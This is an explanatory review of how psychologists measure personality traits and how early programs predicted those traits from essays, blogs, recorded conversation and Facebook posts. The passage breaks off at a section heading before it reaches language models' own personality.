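# Recognising personality from text and dialogue, before and after language models, and why measuring a machine's personality is different

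## Personality traits and how psychologists measure them

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way, and people differ in how strongly they show it. Personality recognition means predicting a person's traits from material such as their essays, messages, recorded speech or video. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025) dates the first automatic classification of personality from text to 2005. Since 2023 researchers have asked large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to estimate people's traits without training the models for the task. Since 2022 they have also given personality questionnaires to the models themselves.

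Studies of personality in text and in language models all use measures from psychology. A program that predicts extraversion from blog posts has usually learned from posts by bloggers who filled in a personality questionnaire, and a language model that scores high on agreeableness has answered questionnaire items that psychologists wrote for people. The meaning of such a score depends on where the questionnaires came from, how much error they carry and how well they predict behaviour.

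### Five traits from a dictionary

The standard model of personality, the Big Five, rests on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people coin words for the differences between people that matter to them, so a language should have words for most of the important traits. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched Webster's unabridged dictionary and found 17,953 words for human characteristics. According to *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors* (Johnson, 2023), they then set aside temporary states ("frantic"), value judgements ("worthy") and words with little bearing on personality ("lean"). About 4,500 words remained. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell reduced these to 35 variables. According to *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008), he kept so few mainly because factor analysis of a larger set would have required too much computation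 at the time.

Factor analysis starts from correlations. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to +1. It is positive when people who are high on one measure tend to be high on the other, and zero when the two have no (linear) relation. Suppose a thousand people rate themselves on "talkative", "assertive", "orderly" and "responsible". The first two ratings rise and fall together across people, and so do the last two, while the pairs have little to do with each other. The method accounts for this pattern by treating each rating as a weighted sum of a few unobserved quantities, the factors, plus a remainder peculiar to the word:

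rating on word i = (weight i1 × factor 1) + (weight i2 × factor 2) + … + remainder i

Researchers name each factor after the words with the largest weights. The factors depend on differences between people, because if everyone gave identical ratings, there would be no correlations and so no factors.

Cattell believed there were about a dozen factors, but others who reanalysed the same data could not confirm them. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal analysed eight samples and found "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence". Since most early studies reused Cattell's 35 variables, the five factors might have resulted from his choice of variables. Lewis Goldberg tested this in 1990 by having people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives. He found the same five factors, and they hardly changed when he extracted more.

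John and colleagues judge that the five factors replicate well in Germanic languages, but that the evidence from non-Western languages is more complex. The fifth factor is the least settled. It resembles intellect in German, and unconventionality or rebelliousness in Dutch and Italian. Some of the disagreement comes from researchers' choices, since two Italian teams that started from the same vocabulary did not find the same factors. Reanalyses across several languages also suggest a possible sixth factor, honesty-humility.

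### The Myers-Briggs alternative

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into distinct types. Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers based it on Carl Jung's theory of psychological types. Test takers choose between paired options, for instance whether "sociable" or "detached" appeals to them more, and their answers put them on one side of each of four divides: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. The possible combinations give 16 types, such as ESTJ or INFP.

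Types of this sort fit people poorly because scores bunch in the middle rather than at two ends. *Typological Approaches to Personality*, a section of David Funder's textbook published by W. W. Norton, gives the example of a 25-point friendliness test that calls everyone above 11 "friendly". The test puts people with 11 and 13 points in different types but people with 16 and 23 in the same one. In *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model* (1989), Robert McCrae and Paul Costa found no real divides between types in the answers of 468 adults. They did find that the four MBTI scales measured aspects of four of the Big Five, all but neuroticism.

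The other common objection is that the types are unstable. According to the textbook, about half of those who retake the test after five weeks come out as a different type. The Myers & Briggs Foundation's *Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator® Instrument* reports that the scores of 1,721 adults tested twice, 6 to 15 weeks apart, correlated between .81 and .86. Both figures can be right, because fairly stable scores can still produce unstable types when each scale is cut in two. If scores follow a bell curve and the cut falls in the middle, a retest correlation of .84 keeps about 82 per cent of people on the same side of one divide. With four independent divides, only .82⁴, or 45 per cent, keep all four letters.

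The foundation's broader defence is that type theory sorts people and was never meant to measure how strong their preferences are. That describes the instrument accurately, but it does not explain why the divide between types is missing. The test's high internal consistency does not settle the matter either. Erford, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)*, pooled 193 studies and found values from .845 to .921, but their sample contained no studies of the test's structure. Psychologists mostly prefer the Big Five, but computer scientists also still use MBTI labels, largely because so much text by people of known type is available online.

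### Scoring a questionnaire

Big Five questionnaires range from a handful of items to 240. *A Survey of Personality Computing* (Vinciarelli and Mohammadi, 2014) reproduces one of the shortest, the BFI-10, which has two items for each trait.

| Trait | Typical adjectives | Item in the direction of the trait | Reverse-keyed item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative | I have an active imagination | I have few artistic interests |
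| Conscientiousness | organised, reliable | I do a thorough job | I tend to be lazy |
| Extraversion | talkative, assertive | I am outgoing, sociable | I am reserved |
| Agreeableness | kind, forgiving | I am generally trusting | I tend to find fault with others |
| Neuroticism | anxious, tense | I get nervous easily | I am relaxed, handle stress well |

When answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the scorer subtracts the answer to a reverse-keyed item from 6 before averaging, because agreement with that item counts against the trait. Someone who answers 2 to "I am reserved" and 5 to "I am outgoing, sociable" gets an extraversion score of ((6 − 2) + 5) / 2 = 4.5. Without the reversal, the score would be 3.5, and an outgoing person would appear only moderately extraverted.

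Reverse-keyed items also guard against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. A person who answers 4 to both extraversion items out of habit gets ((6 − 4) + 4) / 2 = 3, the midpoint of the scale. Two items worded in the same direction would have given 4, making the habit look like sociability. The score of 3 still doesn't show how sociable the person is, but it isn't inflated by acquiescence.

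Psychologists interpret a score of 4.5 by comparing it with other people's scores. If a reference group averages 3.5 with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 0.8, this person is 1.25 standard deviations above the group's average.

### Reliability, and what error does to a correlation

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result across items, occasions or raters. Researchers usually check agreement across items with Cronbach's alpha. For k items, after reversal:

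α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

When the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is zero. When they rise and fall together, the total varies more and alpha is higher. Two items with variance 1 and a correlation of .50 have a total variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × .50 = 3, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/3) = .67. Ten such items would have an alpha of .91, because adding items raises alpha even when the correlations between them stay the same. Short forms therefore tend to have lower alphas. In *Personality Traits and Further Training*, which used the BFI-10 with one extra agreeableness item, alpha ranged from .35 for agreeableness to .66 for extraversion. Low alphas in short scales are partly deliberate, since their makers often pick items that cover different sides of a trait. Ten paraphrases of one sentence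 would have a very high alpha but measure very little. Alpha also doesn't capture changes from one day to the next, which researchers need a retest to detect.

Unreliability weakens every correlation that a score enters. Think of each observed score as a true score plus random error. The error widens the spread of the scores, but because it is unrelated to anything else it adds nothing to what two measures share. Reliability is the fraction of the observed variance that comes from true scores, and the attenuation formula follows:

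observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose agreeableness truly correlates .50 with some habit of word choice, which a program measures with reliability .80. With a long questionnaire of reliability .85, the expected correlation is .50 × √(.85 × .80) = .41. With the short scale, whose reliability is .35, it is .26. Even a program that measured true agreeableness perfectly would produce scores that correlate only √.35 = .59 with the short scale's. Fang, Giachanou and colleagues (*On Text-based Personality Computing*, 2022) reviewed 60 studies that predicted personality from text and found none that addressed measurement error in the questionnaires. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. Two scores from the same questionnaire share the respondent's answering habits, which can raise their correlation instead of lowering it.

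### Validity

Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended trait. Fang and colleagues explain that random error lowers reliability, while systematic error undermines validity. If a neuroticism item measures something else, it will distort the score in the same way every time, so retesting will not reveal the problem.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a test is valid. A test has content validity if its items cover the trait, and structural validity if its factor structure, the pattern of which items rise and fall together, matches the traits it is meant to measure. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity if they do not agree with measures of different traits. In *The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, extraversion on the new questionnaire correlated .83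 with extraversion on the older one and .05 with agreeableness, which is roughly what a valid test should show. A test has criterion validity if it predicts something outside the test, such as behaviour or success at work. There is little evidence that the MBTI does this, and the textbook notes that ESTJs, who are supposedly suited to teaching, are about as common among teachers as among everyone else, at 12 per cent. All these kinds of evidence apply to the population they were collected from, and comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the trait in the same way in both.

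### Self-reports and observer ratings

Most of the scores discussed so far were self-reports, in which people described themselves. For an observer rating, someone else answers the same items in the third person, so "I tend to be lazy" becomes "this person tends to be lazy". Researchers commonly average the ratings of several observers to reduce the effect of any one observer's quirks.

Self-reports and observers' ratings agree only in part. In the Norwegian study, self-reports correlated with colleagues' ratings at .53 for extraversion and .38 for agreeableness. Random error can't explain the whole gap, because even if both measures had a reliability of only .80, the attenuation formula would put the true correlations at about .66 and .48. The rest reflects differences in knowledge and motives. People know their own worries and intentions, but they may also give answers that make them look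 good, especially when a job depends on it. Colleagues see how someone behaves, but only at work, and they can often observe talkativeness more easily than worry or goodwill. Neither source gives a fully accurate picture of a person, and a program trained on self-reports learns to predict something different from one trained on observers' ratings.

### Why traits predict single acts poorly

In 1968 Walter Mischel's book *Personality and Assessment* set off two decades of argument by pointing out how weakly questionnaires predict behaviour. In *Persons, behaviors and situations*, Funder (2009) quotes the passage in which Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlation of .20 to .30 repeatedly found between trait scores and almost anything measured outside a questionnaire. Later work has not changed the figure much, and about .20 is a reasonable estimate for a single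 act. In *Explaining the longitudinal interplay of personality and social relationships in the laboratory*, raters judged how people behaved under observation. Dominant, expressive behaviour correlated .37 with self-reported extraversion, but friendly behaviour correlated only .10 with agreeableness and visible nervousness only .09 with neuroticism. Reports by people who knew the participants gave similar correlations (.40, .07 and .11), so dishonest self-description is not the main reason they are low.

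A correlation of .20 is more useful than it sounds. It raises the accuracy of a guess about which half of the range a person will fall in from 50 per cent to about 60 per cent. Situations have no stronger effects on average. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, also from Funder's textbook, cites a large review in which the typical effect of a situation in social psychology experiments was .21.

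More importantly, a trait is a claim about what someone tends to do. Any one act also depends on the occasion, the company and the person's mood, and these influences partly cancel when one averages over many acts. Suppose each act correlates .20 with the trait and the acts have nothing else in common, so that any two of them correlate .20 × .20 = .04. The average of k acts then correlates with the trait at

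.20 × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × .04)

which gives .54 for ten acts and .71 for twenty-five. This is generous, because real acts share habits and settings as well as traits, and the gain is smaller when they do. The direction is well supported, though. William Fleeson concluded in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that both camps had been right, the situationists about momentary behaviour and the trait theorists about long-run trends. Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher had people describe their recent behaviour again and again over time. Trait scores predicted people's overall levels, yet individuals varied more from one moment to another than they differed from each other, according to the summary in *How Stable, Really?*. What stays put is mostly the ranking. Nearly everyone talks more at a party than in a queue, and the most talkative guest is probably also the most talkative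 person in the queue.

### Recognition, perception and synthesis

Egon Brunswik's lens model links a person's trait to an observer's judgement of it. The trait shows in distal cues, which are anything that others could observe, such as the acoustic energy of a voice, the length of a message or the number of exclamation marks. The observer perceives these as proximal cues (acoustic energy as loudness, for instance) and forms a judgement from them. A cue's ecological validity is how closely it is associated with the trait, and its representation validity is how closely the perceived cue is associated with the judgement. The two can differ, because readers who take exclamation marks as a sign of extraversion will be swayed by them even if extraverts don't use more of them.

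Vinciarelli and Mohammadi use the lens to separate three tasks. Personality recognition infers a person's own trait scores, usually self-reported, from the cues. They note that researchers traditionally treat self-reports as a person's true personality, but this convention ignores the errors just described. Personality perception predicts the traits that observers will attribute to the person. Its usual target is the average of several raters' scores, which may not match any single rater's impression. In personality synthesis, a machine produces cues so that people will attribute a chosen trait to it. It succeeds if they do, whether or not the machine has the trait.

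### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers run it on an enormous body of text and adjust the numbers to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. The resulting model can continue text in the manner of almost any kind of writer. Developers then usually train it further on examples of requests with good replies and on ratings of its own replies. This produces an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests and behaves as an assistant. Users steer the model with a prompt, the text it receives before it writes. In a persona prompt, they ask it to answer as a certain kind of person. To produce a reply, the software normally draws a token at random according to the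 probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore bring different answers, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. For example, given "I am reserved" and a scale from 1 to 5, a model might assign a probability of .6 to "2" and .3 to "3". A researcher can average the answers from repeated runs or, where the developer makes the probabilities available, read them directly.

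## 1999 to 2007: predicting traits from essays and recorded conversation

### Counting words in students' essays

The first programs that predicted personality from text relied on word counts that psychologists had developed for their own purposes. In *Linguistic Styles* (1999), James Pennebaker and Laura King asked whether people's word use is stable and related to their traits. They used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which *The Psychological Meaning of Words* (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2010) describes as a transparent program that counts words in psychologically meaningful categories.

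LIWC uses a dictionary that assigns words to categories such as anger ("hate", "kill"), friends ("pal", "buddy") and inclusion ("with", "and"). It looks up each word of a text, adds one to every category the word belongs to, and gives each total as a percentage of the words in the text. An 800-word essay with eight anger words has an anger score of 1 per cent. Some categories are part of larger ones, so "hate" also counts as a negative emotion word. The method doesn't use context, so "I don't hate him" adds as much to the anger total as "I hate him".

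Pennebaker and King first checked the reliability of language measures in the diaries of 15 addiction patients, class assignments by 35 students and abstracts by 40 social psychologists. More than 36 measures had good internal consistency. They then compared Big Five self-reports from more than 1,200 students with the words those students used when writing down whatever came to mind for 20 minutes. Argamon, Koppel and colleagues report in *Automatically Profiling the Author of an Anonymous Text* that the students were psychology undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote the essays as a course requirement.

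The collection kept growing after 1999. When Mairesse, Walker and colleagues analysed it in *Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality* (2007), it held 2,479 essays with 1.9 million words, or about 766 words per student. Computer scientists call it the Essays corpus and were still testing neural networks on it more than a decade later.

The correlations in this larger corpus were small. None was larger than .20, and none for extraversion was larger than .09. More neurotic students used "I" more often (.15) and more negative emotion words (.18). Students who used more anger words tended to be less agreeable (−.16) and less conscientious (−.14). Students who scored high on openness used longer words (.15) and wrote less about school (−.20). Many of the correlations were still statistically significant, because with 2,479 people a correlation of .04 is enough. Chance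 alone would produce about 25 significant results among the 500 or so correlations that Mairesse and colleagues' measures allow. However, a correlation of .20 is about normal between a trait and a single act, such as writing one essay.

### From correlation to accuracy

Computer scientists usually report accuracy instead of correlation. They split people into a high and a low half on a trait, have a program guess each person's half and count the correct guesses. Guessing at random gives 50 per cent. If the true and predicted scores are both normally distributed, correlate r with each other and are each split at the median, then

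accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. To see why, put both scores on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, call them x and y, and write y = r·x + √(1 − r²)·z, where z is a normally distributed remainder unrelated to x. Now plot each person as a point, with x across and z up. The cloud of points is equally dense in every direction from the centre, so the share of people in a wedge is the wedge's angle divided by 2π. People with above-median x fill the right half of the plot. People with above-median y fill another half, tilted from the first by the angle whose cosine is r. The program is wrong about everyone who falls in one half but not the other, and these people fill two wedges of that angle. The error rate is therefore arccos(r)/π, which leaves the accuracy given by the formula.

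| Correlation | .10 | .20 | .30 | .40 | .56 | .70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53% | 56% | 60% | 63% | 69% | 75% |

The 56 per cent figure for a correlation of .20 is lower than the 60 per cent mentioned in the discussion of single acts because the 60 per cent comes from a simpler rule, 1/2 + r/2. That rule is exact when both measures have only two equally common values.

The formula also gives the chance that the predicted scores put two randomly chosen people in the right order, because the difference between their predicted scores and the difference between their true scores have a correlation of r too. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, introduced the conversion to explain correlations to people without statistical training.

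### The first classifiers

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into groups. To test it fairly, researchers commonly use ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the texts into ten parts, train the classifier on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested it on every part.

Argamon, Dhawle and colleagues (2005), in *Lexical predictors of personality type*, applied this approach to extraversion and neuroticism in the Essays corpus. According to Mairesse and colleagues, the study's features were the frequencies of 675 function words and word categories. Function words, such as "the", "of" and "because", reflect style more than topic. The classifier was a support vector machine, which weights each feature so that the weighted sums separate the two groups by as wide a margin as possible. It reached 58 per cent accuracy for both traits.

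That figure excludes the students who are hardest to classify, because the team had removed the middle third on each trait. Mairesse and colleagues tested the effect of this by running their own classifier with and without the middle third. Including it lowered accuracy from 57 to 55 per cent for extraversion and from 60 to 57 per cent for neuroticism.

In their work on anonymous authors, Argamon and colleagues reported better results for neuroticism, again without the middle third. Function words and parts of speech gave 65.7 per cent on 198 essays. They called this surprisingly high, since close friends average 69 per cent when guessing each other's neuroticism. With 198 essays, the margin of error is nearly 7 points either way. A set of 1,000 content words gave only 53 per cent, but the ten most informative of them ("worry" and "hurt" for neurotic writers, "cool" and "bed" for the others)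 gave 68.2 per cent. Such a gain can be real if the other words are mostly noise, but it can also come from using the test essays to help choose the words.

*Whose thumb is it anyway?* (Oberlander and Nowson, 2006), a study of weblogs, shows how large that second effect can be. Oberlander and Nowson collected a month of personal posts from each of 71 bloggers, about 410,000 words in all, along with their questionnaire scores. They used sequences of two or three words as features for a naive Bayes classifier, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. They left out openness because the bloggers' scores on it were not normally distributed.

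When the researchers split all 71 bloggers into high and low scorers at the mean, predictions from the most frequent word sequences were 51 to 55 per cent accurate, about as good as always naming the larger group. When an algorithm selected the sequences, accuracy rose to between 83 and 93 per cent. By the formula, 93 per cent corresponds to a correlation of .98, which is higher than random error in the questionnaire allows. The algorithm had chosen from sequences that already distinguished high scorers from low scorers in the same collection, so the bloggers used for testing had influenced the choice. With so many sequences and so few people, some sequences will separate the groups by chance. The selected markers look like chance findings. For example, "slowly" at the end of a phrase counted towards neuroticism, and "the game" counted against conscientiousness.

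Oberlander and Nowson wrote that overfitting, or learning chance patterns in a sample, was very likely, and they excluded the automatically selected features from their discussion. In 2007 they tested their models on a different collection of weblogs. Mairesse and colleagues report that accuracy there ranged from 55 per cent for extraversion to 65 per cent for conscientiousness. The upper end is still better than most results on essays, perhaps partly because of the amount of text. The first weblog study had about 5,000 words per person, which averages over many more occasions than a single essay does.

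### Recording everyday conversation

Mairesse and colleagues studied all five traits, in speech as well as writing. For speech they used recordings that Matthias Mehl, Sam Gosling and Pennebaker had made of 96 people. Each participant wore an Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR), which recorded snippets of sound at intervals over two days. Transcribers wrote down only the participants' own words, 97,468 in total, or about 1,015 per person. That is slightly more text per person than in the essays, but from far fewer people.

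The recordings came with two sets of trait scores, one from participants' descriptions of themselves and one from 18 observers who did not know them. Each observer rated a third of the participants after listening to their sound files (about 130 per participant), so each participant's observer score was the average of six ratings. These averages were reliable (.84 across the five traits).

The team described each person with 117 numbers. For the essays, which have no sound or dialogue, it could use only the 102 in the first two rows of the table.

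| Features | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| LIWC | 88 | Mostly the share of words in each category, plus counts such as text length |
| MRC Psycholinguistic Database | 14 | Average properties of the words used, such as how concrete or familiar they are and how early children learn them |
| Utterance type | 4 | Shares of commands, questions, assertions and short prompts such as "yeah" |
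| Voice | 11 | Pitch, loudness, speech rate and time spent speaking |

The last two sets were noisy. The rules that labelled utterances were right 88 per cent of the time overall, but only about half the time for commands and prompts. The voice measurements included other people speaking near the microphone.

### Classification, regression and ranking

Mairesse and colleagues treated prediction as three tasks. In classification, a program predicted whether someone scored in the upper or lower half on a trait. In regression, it predicted the score itself, and the researchers compared its average error with the error from giving everyone the mean score. In ranking, it ordered people by trait, and the researchers counted the pairs it put in the wrong order.

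Their ranking method, RankBoost, uses yes-or-no conditions, such as whether someone speaks at least 0.73 words per second. Each condition has a weight, and a person's ranking score is the sum of the weights of the conditions they meet. Training uses pairs of people whose order is known and adjusts the weights to misorder as few pairs as possible. The team argued that ranking suits personality because a trait score describes a person relative to others. For four of the five traits, RankBoost ordered people significantly better than a classifier that sorted them into five classes.

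The table shows the result from the best combination of algorithm and features for each trait. The ranking results have been converted to the share of pairs ranked in the right order.

| Trait | Essays, self-reports: correct half | Error reduction | Pairs in order | Conversation, observer ratings: correct half | Error reduction | Pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 56% | 1% | 56% | 73% | 24% | 74% |
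| Emotional stability | 58% | 4% | 58% | 74% | 15% | 61% |
| Agreeableness | 56% | 2% | 54% | 61% | 3% (not significant) | 69% |
| Conscientiousness | 56% | 2% | 56% | 68% | 18% | 67% |
| Openness | 63% | 7% | 61% | 65% | 1% (not significant) | 63% |

An error reduction of 7 per cent and an accuracy of 63 per cent describe about the same strength of relationship, although the first sounds much worse. For openness in the essays, predicted scores correlated .33 with the students' own. The formula converts this to an accuracy of 61 per cent, close to the classification result and equal to the ranking result. A correlation of .33 also reduces the typical error by 6 per cent, to √(1 − .33²) = .94 of its original size. For emotional stability the correlation was .24, which gives an accuracy of 58 per cent and an error reduction of 3 per cent, again close to the figures in the table.

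The conversation results are less exact. With 96 people, an accuracy of 73 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points. Picking the best of many combinations on the same data also makes the figures somewhat too high.

Openness was the easiest trait to predict from essays, perhaps partly because of the assignment. One set of learned rules classified students as not open if at least 1.47 per cent of their words concerned school and at least 1.71 per cent concerned motion. Students with little interest in ideas may well spend twenty minutes writing about their timetable, but the rule probably wouldn't work for people who are not students. Argamon and colleagues had warned, in their work on anonymous authors, that content words can reflect the writing situation rather than the writer.

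In conversation, extraversion was the easiest trait to predict, mainly because observers judged talkative people to be extraverted. The number of recorded words correlated .63 with observers' ratings of extraversion. One regression tree, which predicts a score through yes-or-no splits, predicted 4.24 for anyone who spoke more than 1,299 recorded words, on a scale whose highest observed value was 5.5. It predicted 2.86 for people with at most 675 words, a low pitch and a steady volume. In the essays, length had almost no correlation with extraversion (.03), perhaps because everyone wrote alone for the same 20 minutes.

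Adding features did not always improve predictions. In the essays, LIWC alone classified people slightly better than LIWC and MRC together. In conversation, a model using only the 11 voice features ranked 74 per cent of pairs correctly on extraversion, compared with 65 per cent for a model using all 117 features. With more features, a program can learn more patterns that occur only by chance, and a sample of 96 people is too small to rule them out. Utterance types alone never did significantly better than chance, although prompts such as "yeah" correlated .36 with observers' ratings of agreeableness.

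The regression models predicted the observers' average rating of emotional stability about as well as one listener would, but did clearly worse on extraversion and conscientiousness. Their predictions correlated with the average rating at .54 for extraversion, .47 for emotional stability and .44 for conscientiousness. Mairesse and colleagues call these correlations relatively high because two observers agreed with each other at only .54, .29 and .51. However, an average of several ratings is easier to match than a single rating. If two observers' ratings correlate at r, one observer's ratings should correlate at r√5/√(1 + 4r) with the average of five others, which gives .68, .44 and .65.

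### Why observers' ratings were easier to predict

When the researchers trained the same programs on the participants' own descriptions of themselves, no model predicted those self-reports from conversation significantly better than the baseline, and classification accuracies ranged from 33 to 61 per cent. The people and the recordings were the same, so the difference in results comes from the personality scores.

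The correlations between single cues and traits show where it comes from.

| Cue and trait | Essays, self-reports | Conversation, self-reports | Conversation, observer ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger words and conscientiousness | −.14 | −.30 | −.56 |
| Anger words and extraversion | −.03 | −.02 | .37 |
| Anger words and emotional stability | −.08 | .07 | .30 |
| Number of words and extraversion | .03 | .29 | .63 |
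| "I" and emotional stability | −.15 | −.16 | −.41 |
| Average pitch and emotional stability | – | −.25 | −.45 |
| Variation in loudness and emotional stability | – | .28 | .03 |

In the first row, a guess about conscientiousness from anger words alone would be right about 54 per cent of the time in the essays. In the recorded conversations, it would be right about 60 per cent of the time when speakers rated themselves and 69 per cent when observers rated them. The rise from 54 to 60 comes with a change of setting and people, and some of it may be chance because the conversations had only 96 participants. The rise from 60 to 69 comes from using observers' ratings instead of the speakers' own.

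Random error in the self-reports could not explain that second step. If −.30 and −.56 reflected the same true correlation, the attenuation formula would put the self-reports' reliability at only about .24, lower than the .35 of the two- and three-item scales in the previous section, even though these participants filled in a much longer questionnaire.

A better explanation is that the observers knew the participants only from the recordings, which were also the source of the programs' features. Someone filling in a questionnaire about conscientiousness can think of deadlines, unpaid bills and good intentions, very little of which comes up in two days of snippets. Mairesse and colleagues add that the wish to look good may influence self-reports.

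Observers also consistently relied on some cues that did not match how participants described themselves. They rated people who used angry words as more extraverted and more emotionally stable, but those people did not describe themselves that way. In the lens model's terms, anger words had high representation validity for extraversion and almost no ecological validity. A program trained on observers' ratings learns this assumption along with the sound ones, and its measured accuracy goes up as a result. People whose volume varied more described themselves as more emotionally stable, but observers did not rate them that way. The results for pitch are harder to interpret because women's voices are higher on average and the programs were not given the speakers' sex, though the researchers recommended adding it.

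Conversation may still carry information about self-reported personality, despite the failure to predict it. If the correlation were .24, as it was for emotional stability in the essays, the expected accuracy would be 58 per cent. With 96 people, the margin of error is about 10 points, so a study of this size would usually miss such an effect.

A model trained to predict observers' ratings is a model of how personality is perceived. Mairesse and colleagues associate self-ratings with a person's identity and observers' ratings with their reputation, which they point out affects who gets hired or married. They suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that observers are the better source for visible traits such as extraversion, and people themselves for less visible ones such as neuroticism. In *Perception of e-mail personality at zero-acquaintance*, Gill and Oberlander had strangers judge writers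 from their e-mails. Mairesse and colleagues report that the strangers' ratings of neuroticism correlated negatively with the writers' own, which is some evidence that observers are a poor source for that trait. Observers' ratings are still the natural target when the aim is to make an impression, and Mairesse and Walker had already begun testing their models on a program that generates language with a chosen personality.

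## 2008 to 2018: social media data and models that learn their own word lists

### The myPersonality application

Mairesse and colleagues had recordings of 96 people and essays by about 2,500. Researchers soon got much larger samples from myPersonality, a Facebook application that the psychologist David Stillwell launched in 2007. Users took a personality questionnaire and got results they could share with friends. *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) reports that about 4.5 million people installed the application between 2007 and 2012, and that all of them agreed to the anonymous use of their answers for research. Some also let it collect their status updates, which were short posts shown to all their friends. *Women are Warmer but No Less Assertive than Men*, which draws on the same data, reports that these users gave written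 consent for this too.

The application linked each person's questionnaire scores to months or years of text they had written for other reasons. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 75,000 English-speaking users who had each written at least 1,000 words. The average user had written 4,129 words in 206 updates, more than five times the length of a student essay. The sample was still far from representative of the public. The users were 23 years old on average, 62 per cent were women, and all had chosen to take a personality test on Facebook.

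### Letting the data supply the vocabulary

LIWC, the word-counting program behind most earlier work, can only find differences that its creators anticipated. It has categories for social life but none for parties, and none for physical affection, so it misses that agreeable bloggers write "hug" more often. Its lists can also mislead in a new setting. For example, "crude" may be negative in a student's essay but is neutral in a report on crude oil.

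Schwartz and colleagues called such lists a closed vocabulary and replaced them with an open one, taken from the posts themselves. Their software split each post into words, keeping emoticons such as ":-)" whole. It then looked for phrases of two or three words that occurred together more often than chance would predict, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log (probability of the phrase / product of the probabilities of its words)

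If "happy" and "birthday" each make up one word in 1,000, they would appear side by side by chance about once in a million words. If the phrase actually appears once in 10,000 words, it is 100 times as common as expected, and the software keeps it as a unit. Keeping phrases can help because "sick of" is a clearer sign of neuroticism than "sick", which may just mean that someone has a cold. The team dropped words and phrases used by fewer than 1 per cent of users, which left 24,530. It then divided each user's counts by the user's total number of words.

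The team also grouped words into 2,000 topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that treats each message as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. The algorithm starts by assigning every word in every message to a topic at random. It then goes through the words again and again, moving each one towards topics that are already common in the same message and that already contain the same word elsewhere. Words that keep similar company end up together, such as the days of the week. The algorithm knows nothing about who wrote a message or what their personality is. A user's score on a topic is

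p(topic | user) = sum over words of p(topic | word) × p(word | user)

so if "party" makes up 1 per cent of someone's words and has a probability of .30 of belonging to a nightlife topic, it adds .003 to the person's score on that topic.

To find the language that goes with a trait, the researchers ran a separate regression for each word, phrase or topic:

trait score = a + b × use of the word + c × age + d × gender

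All the variables are standardised, so b gives the strength of the association. Age and gender are in the equation because they influence both vocabulary and trait scores. Without them, a word that teenagers use would appear to mark any trait on which teenagers score high.

### Correcting for thousands of tests

Testing 24,530 features at the usual 5 per cent level would produce more than 1,200 significant results by chance. Schwartz and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. They chose an overall rate of .001, so a result counted as significant only if its p-value was below about 4 in 100 million. The chance of even one false positive across all the tests is then at most 1 in 1,000.

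A limit this strict is practical only with a very large sample. A correlation must be at least about 5.5 times its standard error to pass, and the standard error is roughly 1/√n. With the 96 people in the conversation recordings, only correlations above .5 would pass. The limit would be about .11 with the 2,479 student essays, and it is about .02 with 72,000 Facebook users. To show the effect of sample size, the researchers repeated their gender analysis on random subsets, with a more lenient correction. They found no significant words or phrases with 50 people, 7 with 500, 1,489 with 5,000 and 13,152 with 50,000.

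Many of the associations were unsurprising. Extraverts wrote "party" and "love you", introverts "computer" and "Internet", and people high in neuroticism "depressed". Others were new, such as introverts' interest in Japanese cartoons. Emotionally stable people wrote more about sports, holidays, church and teams, and the researchers suggested that an active life may make people more stable. The data fit the reverse explanation equally well, since anxious or depressed people may go out less, or post less about it when they do.

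To predict traits, the team combined all the features in one model, trained it on three quarters of the users and tested it on the rest. Predictions from LIWC categories correlated with self-reported traits at .21 to .29, and predictions from words, phrases and topics at .31 to .42. On average, this difference raises the accuracy of guessing whether someone is high or low on a trait from about 58 to 62 per cent. Adding LIWC to the words, phrases and topics did not improve the predictions.

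### Predicting traits from likes

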